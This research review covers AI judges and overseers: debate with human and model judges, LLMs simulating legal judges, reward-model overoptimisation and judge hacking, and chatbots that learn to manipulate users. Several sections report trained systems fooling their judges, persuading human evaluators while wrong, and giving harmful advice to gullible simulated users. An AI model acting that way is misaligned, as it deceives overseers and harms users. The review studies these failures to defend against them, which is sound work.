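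Two of those other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it. One gained 11 points and the other 4, and neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The average gain across all three groups was about 10 points, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain with an assigned belief. The contrast between people and models depends a good deal on which group and which model are compared.

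An assigned belief may not work like one that a person holds. Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91 per cent of the time when assigned the correct belief and 13 per cent when assigned the false one. Its overall score of 52 per cent resembles that of human judges, but it is an average of two groups that strongly favoured the answer they were assigned. After the debate, the judges assigned the false belief were right only 8 per cent of the time.

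The judges were instructed to answer from their assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. The researchers acknowledge that a judge that kept its assigned view may have been following the first instruction. The COVID-19 experiment also gave GPT-4o human beliefs, along with demographic details, and its accuracy after debate rose by 8 to 9 points. Results with "human-like" judges evidently depend on how forcefully the prompt states the belief.

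The gap in ability between judge and debater may matter too. Claude Sonnet 4 is closely related to the debater, and the small open models may have been too weak to follow the arguments. The researchers suggest that debate works best with a moderate gap, which fits what Kenton and colleagues found. People don't fit this pattern easily, because they presumably had the largest gap and still benefited. If they did, a researcher can't get a good stand-in for a person just by choosing a weak enough model.

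This experiment is a good reason not to assume that a result from one model judge applies to people, or even to another model. A researcher who tested only Claude Sonnet 4 would probably have given up on debate, while one who tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro with assigned beliefs would have been encouraged. The experiment is weaker evidence that human judges in general respond to debate and models don't. The claims used in the experiment were short and factual, and the researchers wrote them without expert review, so the results may not carry over to long technical arguments.

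### Models that follow the law more strictly than judges

All these experiments score judges against an answer key. Legal experiments are harder to score because a professional judge may depart from the letter of the law on purpose.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes. The experimenters varied whether an earlier ruling favoured upholding the conviction or overturning it. They also varied whether the commander was sympathetic and regretted the violence, or was unsympathetic and mocked the court. Only the earlier ruling was supposed to matter legally.

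GPT-4o followed the earlier ruling and ignored the commander's character, while the judges did the opposite. They differed most when the commander was sympathetic but the earlier ruling favoured upholding the conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, and the judges upheld it 40 per cent of the time. Law students in a similar experiment decided much as GPT-4o did.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, mostly without success. When they asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it predicted 17 or 18 whatever the facts. When they told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy, it mentioned the commander's good deeds and dismissed them. They also told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges weigh policy and morality as well as rules, but it still upheld the conviction and gave policy reasons. Sympathy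 changed its answers only when they asked it to assess the trial court as a legal scholar. By the paper's description, it then agreed more often with convicting the sympathetic commander, the reverse of the judges' tendency.

One likely reason is that none of the human judges mentioned sympathy in their written explanations. A model trained on judicial opinions learns how judges justify their decisions, which may differ from how they reach them. More training on such text might not help. Park and colleagues' digital twins similarly reproduced people's stated opinions much better than their choices in games with money at stake.

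Newer models did not reliably match the human judges more closely. GPT-4o's rates of upholding convictions differed from the judges' by an average of 21 percentage points across the four versions of the case. The difference was about 60 points for Gemini 3 Pro, and for GPT-4.1 it was 7 points at one setting and 25 at another. All these figures are rough because there were only about eight judges for each version.

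In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran used a more ordinary case, which another experiment had given to 61 federal judges. A car accident had left a passenger with injuries that a court valued at $750,000. The judge had to decide whether to apply Nebraska law, which allowed the full amount, or Kansas law, which capped it at $250,000. Some judges worked under a fixed rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. Others worked under a looser standard that favours the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both people lived.

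GPT-5 gave the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, while the human judges gave it 52 per cent of the time. The judges applied the cap in 31 per cent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 per cent, and they avoided it more under the loose standard than under the fixed rule. They seem to have disliked leaving a badly injured woman with a third of her compensation. Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures from the expected answer were errors, because the looser standard arguably gave them some discretion.

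Whether the models were better judges than the humans depends on the standard, because there is no agreed answer on whether remorse or an unfair cap should have counted. GPT-5 was more accurate than the human judges if the standard is the written law, but the experiment can't show who was right if the standard is a just outcome. Posner and Saran reject the conclusion that the models were better judges in the war crimes case, because it would mean that law students are also better judges than the professionals. That argument is weak, because students could apply a precedent more strictly than experienced judges do and still be worse at the rest of the job.

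But most of these models failed as simulations of federal judges by either standard. A lawyer who used GPT-5 to predict whether a court would apply the cap would often be wrong because GPT-5 followed the law.

### Human mistakes that a simulation would have to copy

Debate and similar methods exist partly to protect overseers from their own mistakes, so experiments on these methods need judges who make those mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied one such mistake, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. They told participants that an AI was usually but not always right, then observed how participants checked its answers. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and the AI answered 75 per cent of them correctly.

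In the first study, 192 people could question the AI before deciding. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, which was still below the AI's, so they would have done better to accept every answer. But they moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong, and some noticed the AI contradicting itself.

The second study gave 106 freelancers much more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Their final accuracy was about the same as the AI's, at 73 to 74 per cent. But the research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in the group paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took confirmation of any part of the AI's explanation as support for its conclusion.

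A simulated judge could match these people's accuracy without sharing this weakness. Suppose an AI is right 75 per cent of the time. One overseer accepts 90 per cent of its right answers and 75 per cent of its wrong ones. Another accepts 74 per cent of its right answers and 26 per cent of its wrong ones. Both reach the correct verdict about 74 per cent of the time, so an experimenter who compared only their overall accuracy would think the second simulated the first very well, even though the first accepts nearly three times as many wrong answers.

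Simulated judges can also be tested on consultancy with a wrong consultant. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who started with the right answer and then faced a consultant arguing against it kept their answer only 49 per cent of the time. A simulation that kept the right answer in these cases would make consultancy look safer than it is.

Model judges have reproduced part of the pattern seen in human judges. When Kenton and colleagues let the stronger AI choose which answer to defend, their model judges caught more of its mistakes if an opponent argued back. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people who read arguments for both answers were also more accurate when the AI was wrong, although this came from an exploratory analysis and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Opposing arguments made the model judges less accurate when the stronger AI was right, but did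 not have this effect on people, so the experiments with models exaggerated the harm.

### When to ask for resemblance and when for accuracy

A simulation needs to resemble people when a developer uses it to predict what people will do, such as whether human reviewers will notice a flaw in an AI's work, which arguments will mislead them, or whether they will trust a warning. Being more accurate than people is a defect in such a simulation. If a developer had used the persona judges to predict how well the COVID-19 participants would do after a debate, the estimate would have been about 7 points too high, and a safety plan that relied on those people would have been too optimistic.

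When a model's verdict takes effect directly, for example when it marks a proof or blocks a dangerous action by an AI agent, accuracy matters more than resemblance to human judges. Such a judge shouldn't copy human weaknesses, such as becoming more gullible after 20 minutes of research.

If a developer plans to use a model as the permanent overseer, experiments with that model test the actual overseer rather than a simulated human, and results from human judges matter much less. The findings apply to that particular model, though, and a system in training may learn to exploit it.

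Some questions, such as how much mercy a court should show, have no ground truth apart from human judgment. The result then depends on whose judgment the developer chooses to match. In the war crimes case, the same GPT-4o verdicts would match those of law students fairly well but those of federal judges poorly.

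## Whether a proxy survives training against it

A developer who checks a model judge against people uses a system's current answers. If the developer then trains the system to win the judge's approval, its answers change, and the judge's measured rate of agreement with people describes answers the system no longer gives. Training also biases the new answers toward whatever the judge overrates. This can lead to judge hacking, as in the earlier example, where a retrained system's approval rose while its accuracy fell.

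This can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong in a way that makes the judge rate it above every correct answer. A developer who checks 200 random answers has an 82 per cent chance of seeing none of these, and finding one would hardly change the agreement rate. But if the system writes 1,000 answers to a question and the developer keeps the one the judge rates highest, a procedure called best-of-n sampling, there is a 63 per cent chance of keeping one of these wrong answers. With 5,000 answers, the chance is over 99 per cent. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it makes a system more likely to repeat whatever the judge has rewarded.

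Drug screening is a mild version of training against a proxy. A laboratory that puts 1,000 compounds through the forced swim test and keeps those that most reduce floating will keep stimulants along with antidepressants. But the laboratory selects only once or twice, while a training run makes hundreds or thousands of adjustments, each building on the last.

### How far a system can be optimised

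Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human comparisons would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked its score on the large one.

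The small models' scores kept climbing, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the large model's score R, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − βd)

R = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the system has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they diminish. In the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, so a developer who goes twice as far as the best stopping point loses all of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

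Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in quality to a shift toward answers unlike those the small models had learned from, where features that used to indicate quality no longer do. Random error in the judge can't explain the fall. If a judge's score is true quality plus random error, both normally distributed with the same variance, about half of any increase in the score is real, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but would not decline.

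Larger reward models held up better, as did those trained on more comparisons. But Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that extra comparisons help slowly. In their account the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds risk without adding quality. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises √log M by only 22 per cent. The formula comes from an idealised model, but it closely fitted experiments in which a reward model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) replaced the human raters.

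Both studies take a model's score as the truth, but a system can learn to mislead the model that scores it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to copy a large "gold-standard" judge, then trained systems against the small ones. One small judge, with 14 billion parameters, scored answers without reasoning first. Its agreement with the gold standard was 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but systems trained against it got poor scores from the gold standard. An even smaller judge that reasoned before scoring had a slightly lower agreement of 0.86, but systems trained against it got high scores from the gold standard. When the researchers read the answers of one of these systems, they found that it had learned to mislead the gold standard as well as the small judge.

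The agreement rates therefore did not show which judge would remain reliable in training. The gold-standard scores were also misleading, and only reading the answers revealed the failure.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, who sometimes approved of answers that were bad for them. The conversations included therapy-style chats, travel bookings and political questions. The chatbots had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases, but within a few rounds of training on user approval they were behaving harmfully.

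In one version of the therapy-style chats, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. Their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to give these users harmful advice while treating the rest appropriately. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the change.

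Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings, but with travel bookings it left the chatbot with a subtler fault in place of an obvious one.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they chose settings where they expected trouble, so their experiments show what training can do when a susceptible minority exists, but not how large that minority is in practice. A trained system can also mislead real people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on an imperfect reward led a model to persuade human evaluators even when it was wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, accuracy improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Replacing a simulated judge with people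 would therefore not solve the problem by itself.

### Twelve pairings of system and judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) compared how badly different judges fail. Wang started with two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, that had learned to solve school maths problems from worked solutions. Wang then trained them further against eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 pairings. Each judge received the problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and classified the solution's final answer as right or wrong. Wang did not ask the judges to imitate people.

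Approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Accuracy on 200 held-out problems, averaged over repeated runs, never rose by more than 4 percentage points, and in several pairings it fell substantially. The table shows the smaller model's results before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | Judge's skill before training | Answers approved (%) | Answers correct (%) | Depth of failure (%) |
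|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60 → 88 | 33 → 30 | 67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 59 → 94 | 33 → 21 | 85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60 → 91 | 33 → 11 | 83 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 | 98 |

Skill is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. Depth of failure is

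(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers that passed a fixed score before training and F is the share that passed it late in training. A depth of 100 per cent means that every wrong answer now passes.

With the Qwen2.5 3B judge, approval rose from 57 to 91 per cent during training, while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. At most 25 of every 91 approved answers could then have been correct, so at least 72 per cent of approvals were mistakes, compared with at least 42 per cent before training.

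Wang also ran a control in which the reward came from the correct answers instead of a judge. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of improvement under the judges was due to the judges. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its lack of improvement can't be attributed to them. But it ended the control at 32 per cent, about where it had started, so the judges probably caused the falls to 2 and 9 per cent. It is less certain that they caused the fall to 25 per cent.

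A developer watching the training run could easily have missed all this, because accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, as it would if the models were learning. During training, a model chooses its words partly at random, and when Wang checked four of the pairings, the models had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers they already favoured. With the Qwen2.5 3B judge, the smaller model's accuracy rose 13 points in 50 steps under random sampling, but only 0.4 points without it. The same thing happened early in the control runs, so it comes from this kind of training and is not a sign of judge hacking.

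Better judges failed less deeply, with a correlation of −0.69 between skill and depth across the 12 pairings (95 per cent confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within the Qwen2.5, Llama and OLMo families, larger judges also failed less deeply. Across families, size predicted depth poorly, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had depths ranging from 37 to 85 per cent. Skill was an imperfect predictor too. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B started with almost the same skill, but their depths differed by 15 points.

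Alternatively, the gap in ability between the judge and the system may matter more than the judge's own quality. In a comparison that Wang specified in advance, the gap was wider between the smaller model and its 3B judge than between the larger model and its 7B judge. If the gap mattered more, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long, but the system fooled it 3.5 times sooner. This is evidence against the gap explanation, though 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one judge was smaller than the system it judged, and it solved the problems about as well as that system did. The study therefore provides little evidence about overseers who are clearly less capable than the AI they oversee.

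The experiment was also limited to one set of school maths problems, one prompt, judges that answered yes or no without reasoning, and two to four runs per pairing. Its models were far smaller than commercial systems.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same pattern in a model with 4 billion parameters that learned from its own verdicts on school maths answers. Its approval rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by making the model answer without writing out its reasoning. The reason this matters is simple arithmetic:

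approval − accuracy = (1 − A)F − AM

where A is accuracy, F is the share of wrong answers the judge approves and M is the share of correct answers it rejects. The gap can never exceed 1 − A. A system that is right 20 per cent of the time can have a gap of up to 80 points, while one that is right 84 per cent of the time can have a gap of at most 16. When Zhou let the models write out their reasoning, accuracy was much higher and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Strong systems therefore have little room to mislead a judge on easy work. They have much more on problems they usually get wrong, and those are often the problems where people most need a reliable judge.

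### Where imperfect stand-ins were good enough

A stand-in for people can be useful for training even when it often disagrees with them. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a computer-animated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. One version learned from the preferences of a human crowd and the other from synthetic preferences. In the first round, the two sets matched on only 58 to 75 per cent of pairs. The two versions still performed about equally well until the last of ten rounds of feedback.

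After that, the synthetic preferences produced better results. On the standing task, the figure trained on synthetic preferences reached 96 per cent of the performance of a figure trained directly on the task's official score, compared with 61 per cent for the figure trained on human preferences. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people found it harder to guide the figure once its movements were close to the goal.

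Metcalf and colleagues conclude that researchers can use synthetic labels to develop training methods, which was also the purpose of AlpacaFarm's simulated raters. But Metcalf's synthetic preferences came from the task's official score, not from a language model. The experiment also used that score to measure success, so the labels had no errors for training to exploit. This is good evidence that a proxy doesn't always need to agree closely with people, but little evidence that a model judge that makes mistakes would survive training against it.

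Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran a more relevant test in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained assistants in conversation with different simulated users, used the same model judges to score every conversation, and then had 283 people compare the assistants on writing tasks. One simulated user was a language model instructed to act as a user. Training against it raised an assistant's score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6 per cent of the time. When the simulated user had been further trained on real users' messages, people preferred the resulting assistant to the untrained one 58.1 per cent of the time.

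Since the judges were the same, the difference came from the simulated users. Simulating users with a larger model produced no significant improvement in tests scored by other model judges, but using a larger model trained on real messages did. Variety may be part of the explanation. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an agent whose training reward rose while its competence fell, because its simulated user behaved too predictably. A more varied simulated user avoided the decline. Suh's human test found a modest gain, a 58 per cent preference, and covered only writing with a small assistant. Still, it shows that training against simulated people can produce an assistant that real people prefer, at least when the simulation is built from human data.

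### Protecting the judge during training

One remedy is to collect new human judgments throughout training. Gao and colleagues predict from their formula that if a developer divides reinforcement learning into k equal stages and retrains the reward model on fresh human comparisons at each one, the final true score should rise by βd log k. The fresh comparisons cover the system's current answers, so the reward model no longer depends on agreement with old ones. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. They tested a common precaution, a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and found that it worked no better than stopping earlier.

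In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind instead gave the judge help from a critic. They trained one model both to solve hard maths problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes that approved the solution, r, and the critic's was 1 − r. The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, without the critic. Neither version used the correct answers in training.

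In the baseline, accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell while approval kept rising, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline's peak and that result.

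The two-point gain in accuracy is small. The stability matters more, because a developer who lacks the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training. Slower training may explain some of the stability, since the debate version used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the solver, but it doesn't easily explain the higher peak.

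The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs without a limit on the length of its criticism, it soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues therefore capped criticisms at 150 words, and they think debate training without some such restriction is likely to lead to judge hacking. The drawback of the cap is that some errors take more words to explain. When they weakened the judge, a critic alone gave less protection, but letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge.

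Zhou's remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. The judge then approved about 1 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 72 per cent when its instructions merely told it to recompute the answer. Used as the training reward, this method kept false approvals at zero. A judge that works independently approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so

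F ≤ 1 − s

where s is the share of those problems that the judge can solve. Zhou's judge could solve about 93 per cent of them. For a judge that could solve only 30 per cent, the formula would allow it to approve up to 70 per cent of wrong answers. The method also needs a definite answer to commit to, which rules out most questions of taste or advice.

Debate is meant to help judges who can't solve the problem alone, so it has the better chance of working for overseers less capable than the system. But the evidence so far comes from maths, with a model as the judge. In other experiments, debate has affected human and model judges differently, so a cap on criticism that protects Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite may be too loose or too strict for a person.

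## Whether more simulated judgments make up for weak ones

A developer with a weak simulated judge may try to compensate by collecting more verdicts, since a thousand more verdicts cost very little. Drug companies had a similar opportunity when testing compounds became much cheaper. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that advances in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. The cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, and most of that cost came from failures.

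### Why a better screen can beat a bigger one

Scannell and Bosley built a simple model to explain this. Each candidate drug has a score Y on a screening test and a true outcome R, such as its benefit to patients. Both follow a normal distribution, and the correlation between them is ρ. The company develops a candidate if Y reaches a threshold y, and the candidate succeeds if R reaches a threshold r. The company wants as many of its chosen candidates as possible to succeed, so it wants a high value of

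P(R ≥ r | Y ≥ y)

It can raise this probability by setting a stricter screening threshold, but then it has to test more candidates. Accepting only the top hundredth means testing about 100 candidates for each one chosen, and accepting only the top thousandth means testing about 1,000. If one candidate in 100 would succeed, the model gives these success rates among the chosen candidates:

| Correlation ρ | 100 tested per choice | 1,000 tested per choice | 10,000 tested per choice |
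|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 93% | over 99% |

With 100 tests per choice, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.3 helps more than running ten times as many tests, and almost as much as running a hundred times as many. Scannell and Bosley found that a change of 0.1 in ρ mattered more than a tenfold change in testing over much of the range they examined. Extra testing helped greatly only when ρ was already high.

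Those results are calculated from the model's assumptions, but the explanation of what happened to the drug industry is a hypothesis. Scannell and Bosley suggest that once the best screening models had led to good treatments, researchers no longer needed them and moved on to diseases with worse models. A small fall in average validity could then have cancelled huge gains in speed. They admit that estimates of a screening model's validity are educated guesses at best, so nobody can check the hypothesis directly. Their equations also allow a different explanation. As existing treatments improve, a new drug has to be better to succeed, so fewer candidates are good enough, and an unchanged screen will pick more failures.

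The same trade-off appears when a developer picks the single best of k candidates, such as k versions of a chatbot's instructions. If a judge's scores correlate with true quality at ρ, the expected gain over a random choice is

ρ × (expected maximum of k standard normal draws)

The expected maximum is 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 that chooses among 10 versions therefore gains 0.77 standard deviations of quality, while a judge with a correlation of 0.2 that chooses among 1,000 gains only 0.65. The weaker judge would need about 10,000 versions to match the stronger one. Even then, the formula favours large searches, because it assumes that the correlation holds among the highest-scoring versions. In over-optimisation experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality eventually fell as the search continued.

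### A thousand treatments for stroke

Stroke researchers ran one of the largest searches for treatments using animal models. *1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke* (O'Collins, Macleod and colleagues, 2006) counted 1,026 candidate treatments in reports going back to 1957. Researchers had tested 912 of them only in animal models and given the other 114 to patients. In experiments that blocked an artery in an animal's brain, 62 per cent of results favoured the treatment.

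Few of these treatments helped patients. *Analysis of early phase and subsequent phase III stroke studies of neuroprotectants* found 46 late-stage trials of 34 treatments meant to protect the brain. In 43 of them the treatment made no significant difference, and in two it did worse than the control. The only positive trial tested the drug NXY-059, but a later, larger trial did not confirm the benefit. NXY-059 had done well in animals and met every standard on O'Collins and colleagues' checklist.

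*Are researchers moving away from animal models* concludes that none of more than 1,000 protective drugs tested in animals benefited people with stroke. The record is slightly better if it includes everything O'Collins and colleagues counted, since they also listed aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug alteplase, which doctors use. Researchers disagree about how much animal studies contributed to the success of alteplase. *Resveratrol and Curcumin in Stroke Therapy* credits them with predicting its benefits, the risk of bleeding and the need to give it quickly. *Are researchers moving away from animal models* argues that researchers tested clot-dissolving drugs for stroke because the drugs had worked against heart attacks, and that animal studies only helped to set the dose.

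Researchers seem to have paid little attention to animal results when choosing which treatments to give patients. The treatments that reached patients had reduced brain damage in animals by 31 per cent on average, compared with 24 per cent for those that did not, a difference that could be due to chance. For about half of the treatments given to patients, the first report of human use came before the first report from the main type of animal experiment. The failures are therefore not a clean test of how well animal experiments screen treatments, and testing more treatments in animals can't improve choices made without the results.

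More animal experiments could not remove errors that the experiments shared. *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?* (van der Worp, Howells and colleagues, 2010) discusses evidence that unpublished negative results led reviews to overstate benefits in animals by about 30 per cent. Adding more studies with the same bias would only make the wrong estimate look more precise. *The dilemma of neuroprotection trials in times of successful endovascular recanalization* suggests that the experiments also shared a biological error. Animal studies usually test whether a drug limits the brain damage that develops after blood flow returns, and this later damage may be much less important in patients. If so, repeating these studies in more animals would not correct the error.

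### Repeating one judge

A language model's verdicts vary at random, and repetition removes that kind of error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts from the same judge 86.6 per cent of the time. Reaching 90 per cent agreement took about three verdicts, and reaching 95 per cent took 11. But these figures only measure agreement with the judge's most common verdict, which may be wrong.

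Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked the same model to judge each item several times, took a majority vote, and checked the verdicts against correct answers. On LLMBar, a deliberately difficult set of paired answers, the errors of repeated Qwen3 judges correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 means every repeat makes the same mistakes. For MiniMax judges, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote, 47.5 per cent with three and 48.2 per cent with five.

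That judge was worse than a coin toss, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy, to about 43 per cent. The effect of correlation is easier to see with a judge that is right 70 per cent of the time. Five independent votes would raise its accuracy to 84 per cent, but if its errors correlate at 0.95, five votes would leave it at 70 per cent, according to the formula that Yang and colleagues use to correct for correlation. Their corrected predictions were within 2 percentage points of the observed accuracy for every panel that repeated a single model.

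Repetition therefore does little to raise ρ, which is what matters in Scannell and Bosley's model. If each score correlates with the truth at r and with every other score at c, the average of m scores correlates with the truth at

r × √(m / [1 + (m − 1)c])

This can't exceed r/√c, however large m becomes. With r at 0.5 and c at 0.95, the limit is 0.51, so even a million repeats would add almost nothing to a single score. If the scores had only the truth in common, c would be 0.25, and averaging ten scores would give a correlation of 0.88 with the truth.

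### Panels of different models

Developers can try to make errors more independent by combining different models. Statisticians summarise the result as an effective number of judges,

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ̄]

where n is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. As judges with the same average correlation join the panel, this number approaches 1/ρ̄ but never exceeds it.

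*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, made by giving five small open-weight models two prompts each. Their errors correlated at 0.21 on average, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The paper also compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test for judges.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
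|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from different companies, but all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adjusting for how difficult the small models found each item barely changed the correlation among the leading models, and Hossain and colleagues could not identify its cause. Adding weaker models supplied more independent evidence, but the larger panel was less accurate on this test than the three leading models alone. On a separate set of safety judgments, the larger panel did better, scoring 71.3 per cent to the leading models' 68.0. The effective number measures how precisely a panel's average is known, so a high number doesn't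 guarantee good verdicts.

Ignoring the correlation can also make a difference between two AI systems look more certain than it is. Ten judges comparing 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but on only 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues drew thousands of such sets from their data. For one type of question, they found a statistically significant difference in 79 per cent of sets when they counted every vote separately, but in 52 per cent when they treated each pair as one observation. For mathematics questions, the two methods almost always gave the same result.

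Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had answers from 100 people, and a model was counted as wrong if it disagreed with the human majority. The nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, which independent judges would almost never do. Even when the models were unanimous, they matched the human majority only 91 per cent of the time.

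Kohli also found that the best single model did about as well as the panel on these questions and better on two other sets. This comparison favours the single model, because a developer usually can't tell which model is best without first collecting human answers. Panels can also beat their best member, as in *SynthAVE* (2026), where a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts checked product labels better than any single combination. The paper estimated that the 21 combinations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

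A judge with a different design may still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no explanation. They took 84 of its most confident errors on rating scales and gave the same cases to three ordinary language-model judges. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96 per cent of their verdicts. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be about 50 per cent. For a second model of the same type, the rate was 86.5 per cent.

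Some of these repeated errors may not be failures of judgment. Human raters had disagreed about most of the cases that several people rated. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that raters followed conventions missing from the instructions the models received, such as how good an essay must be to earn the top mark. If so, adding those conventions to the instructions might correct every judge at once, which a larger panel could not do.

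### The limit on saving human labels

Even when developers keep a human anchor sample, a large supply of model verdicts can save only so much human work. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit for the case where the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Let b be the share of the model's answers that are correct, and a the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct. If

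0.5 ≤ a ≤ b

then the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is at most 0.5. By the effective-sample formula for prediction-powered inference, each human label can then do the work of at most two. The judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it supplies.

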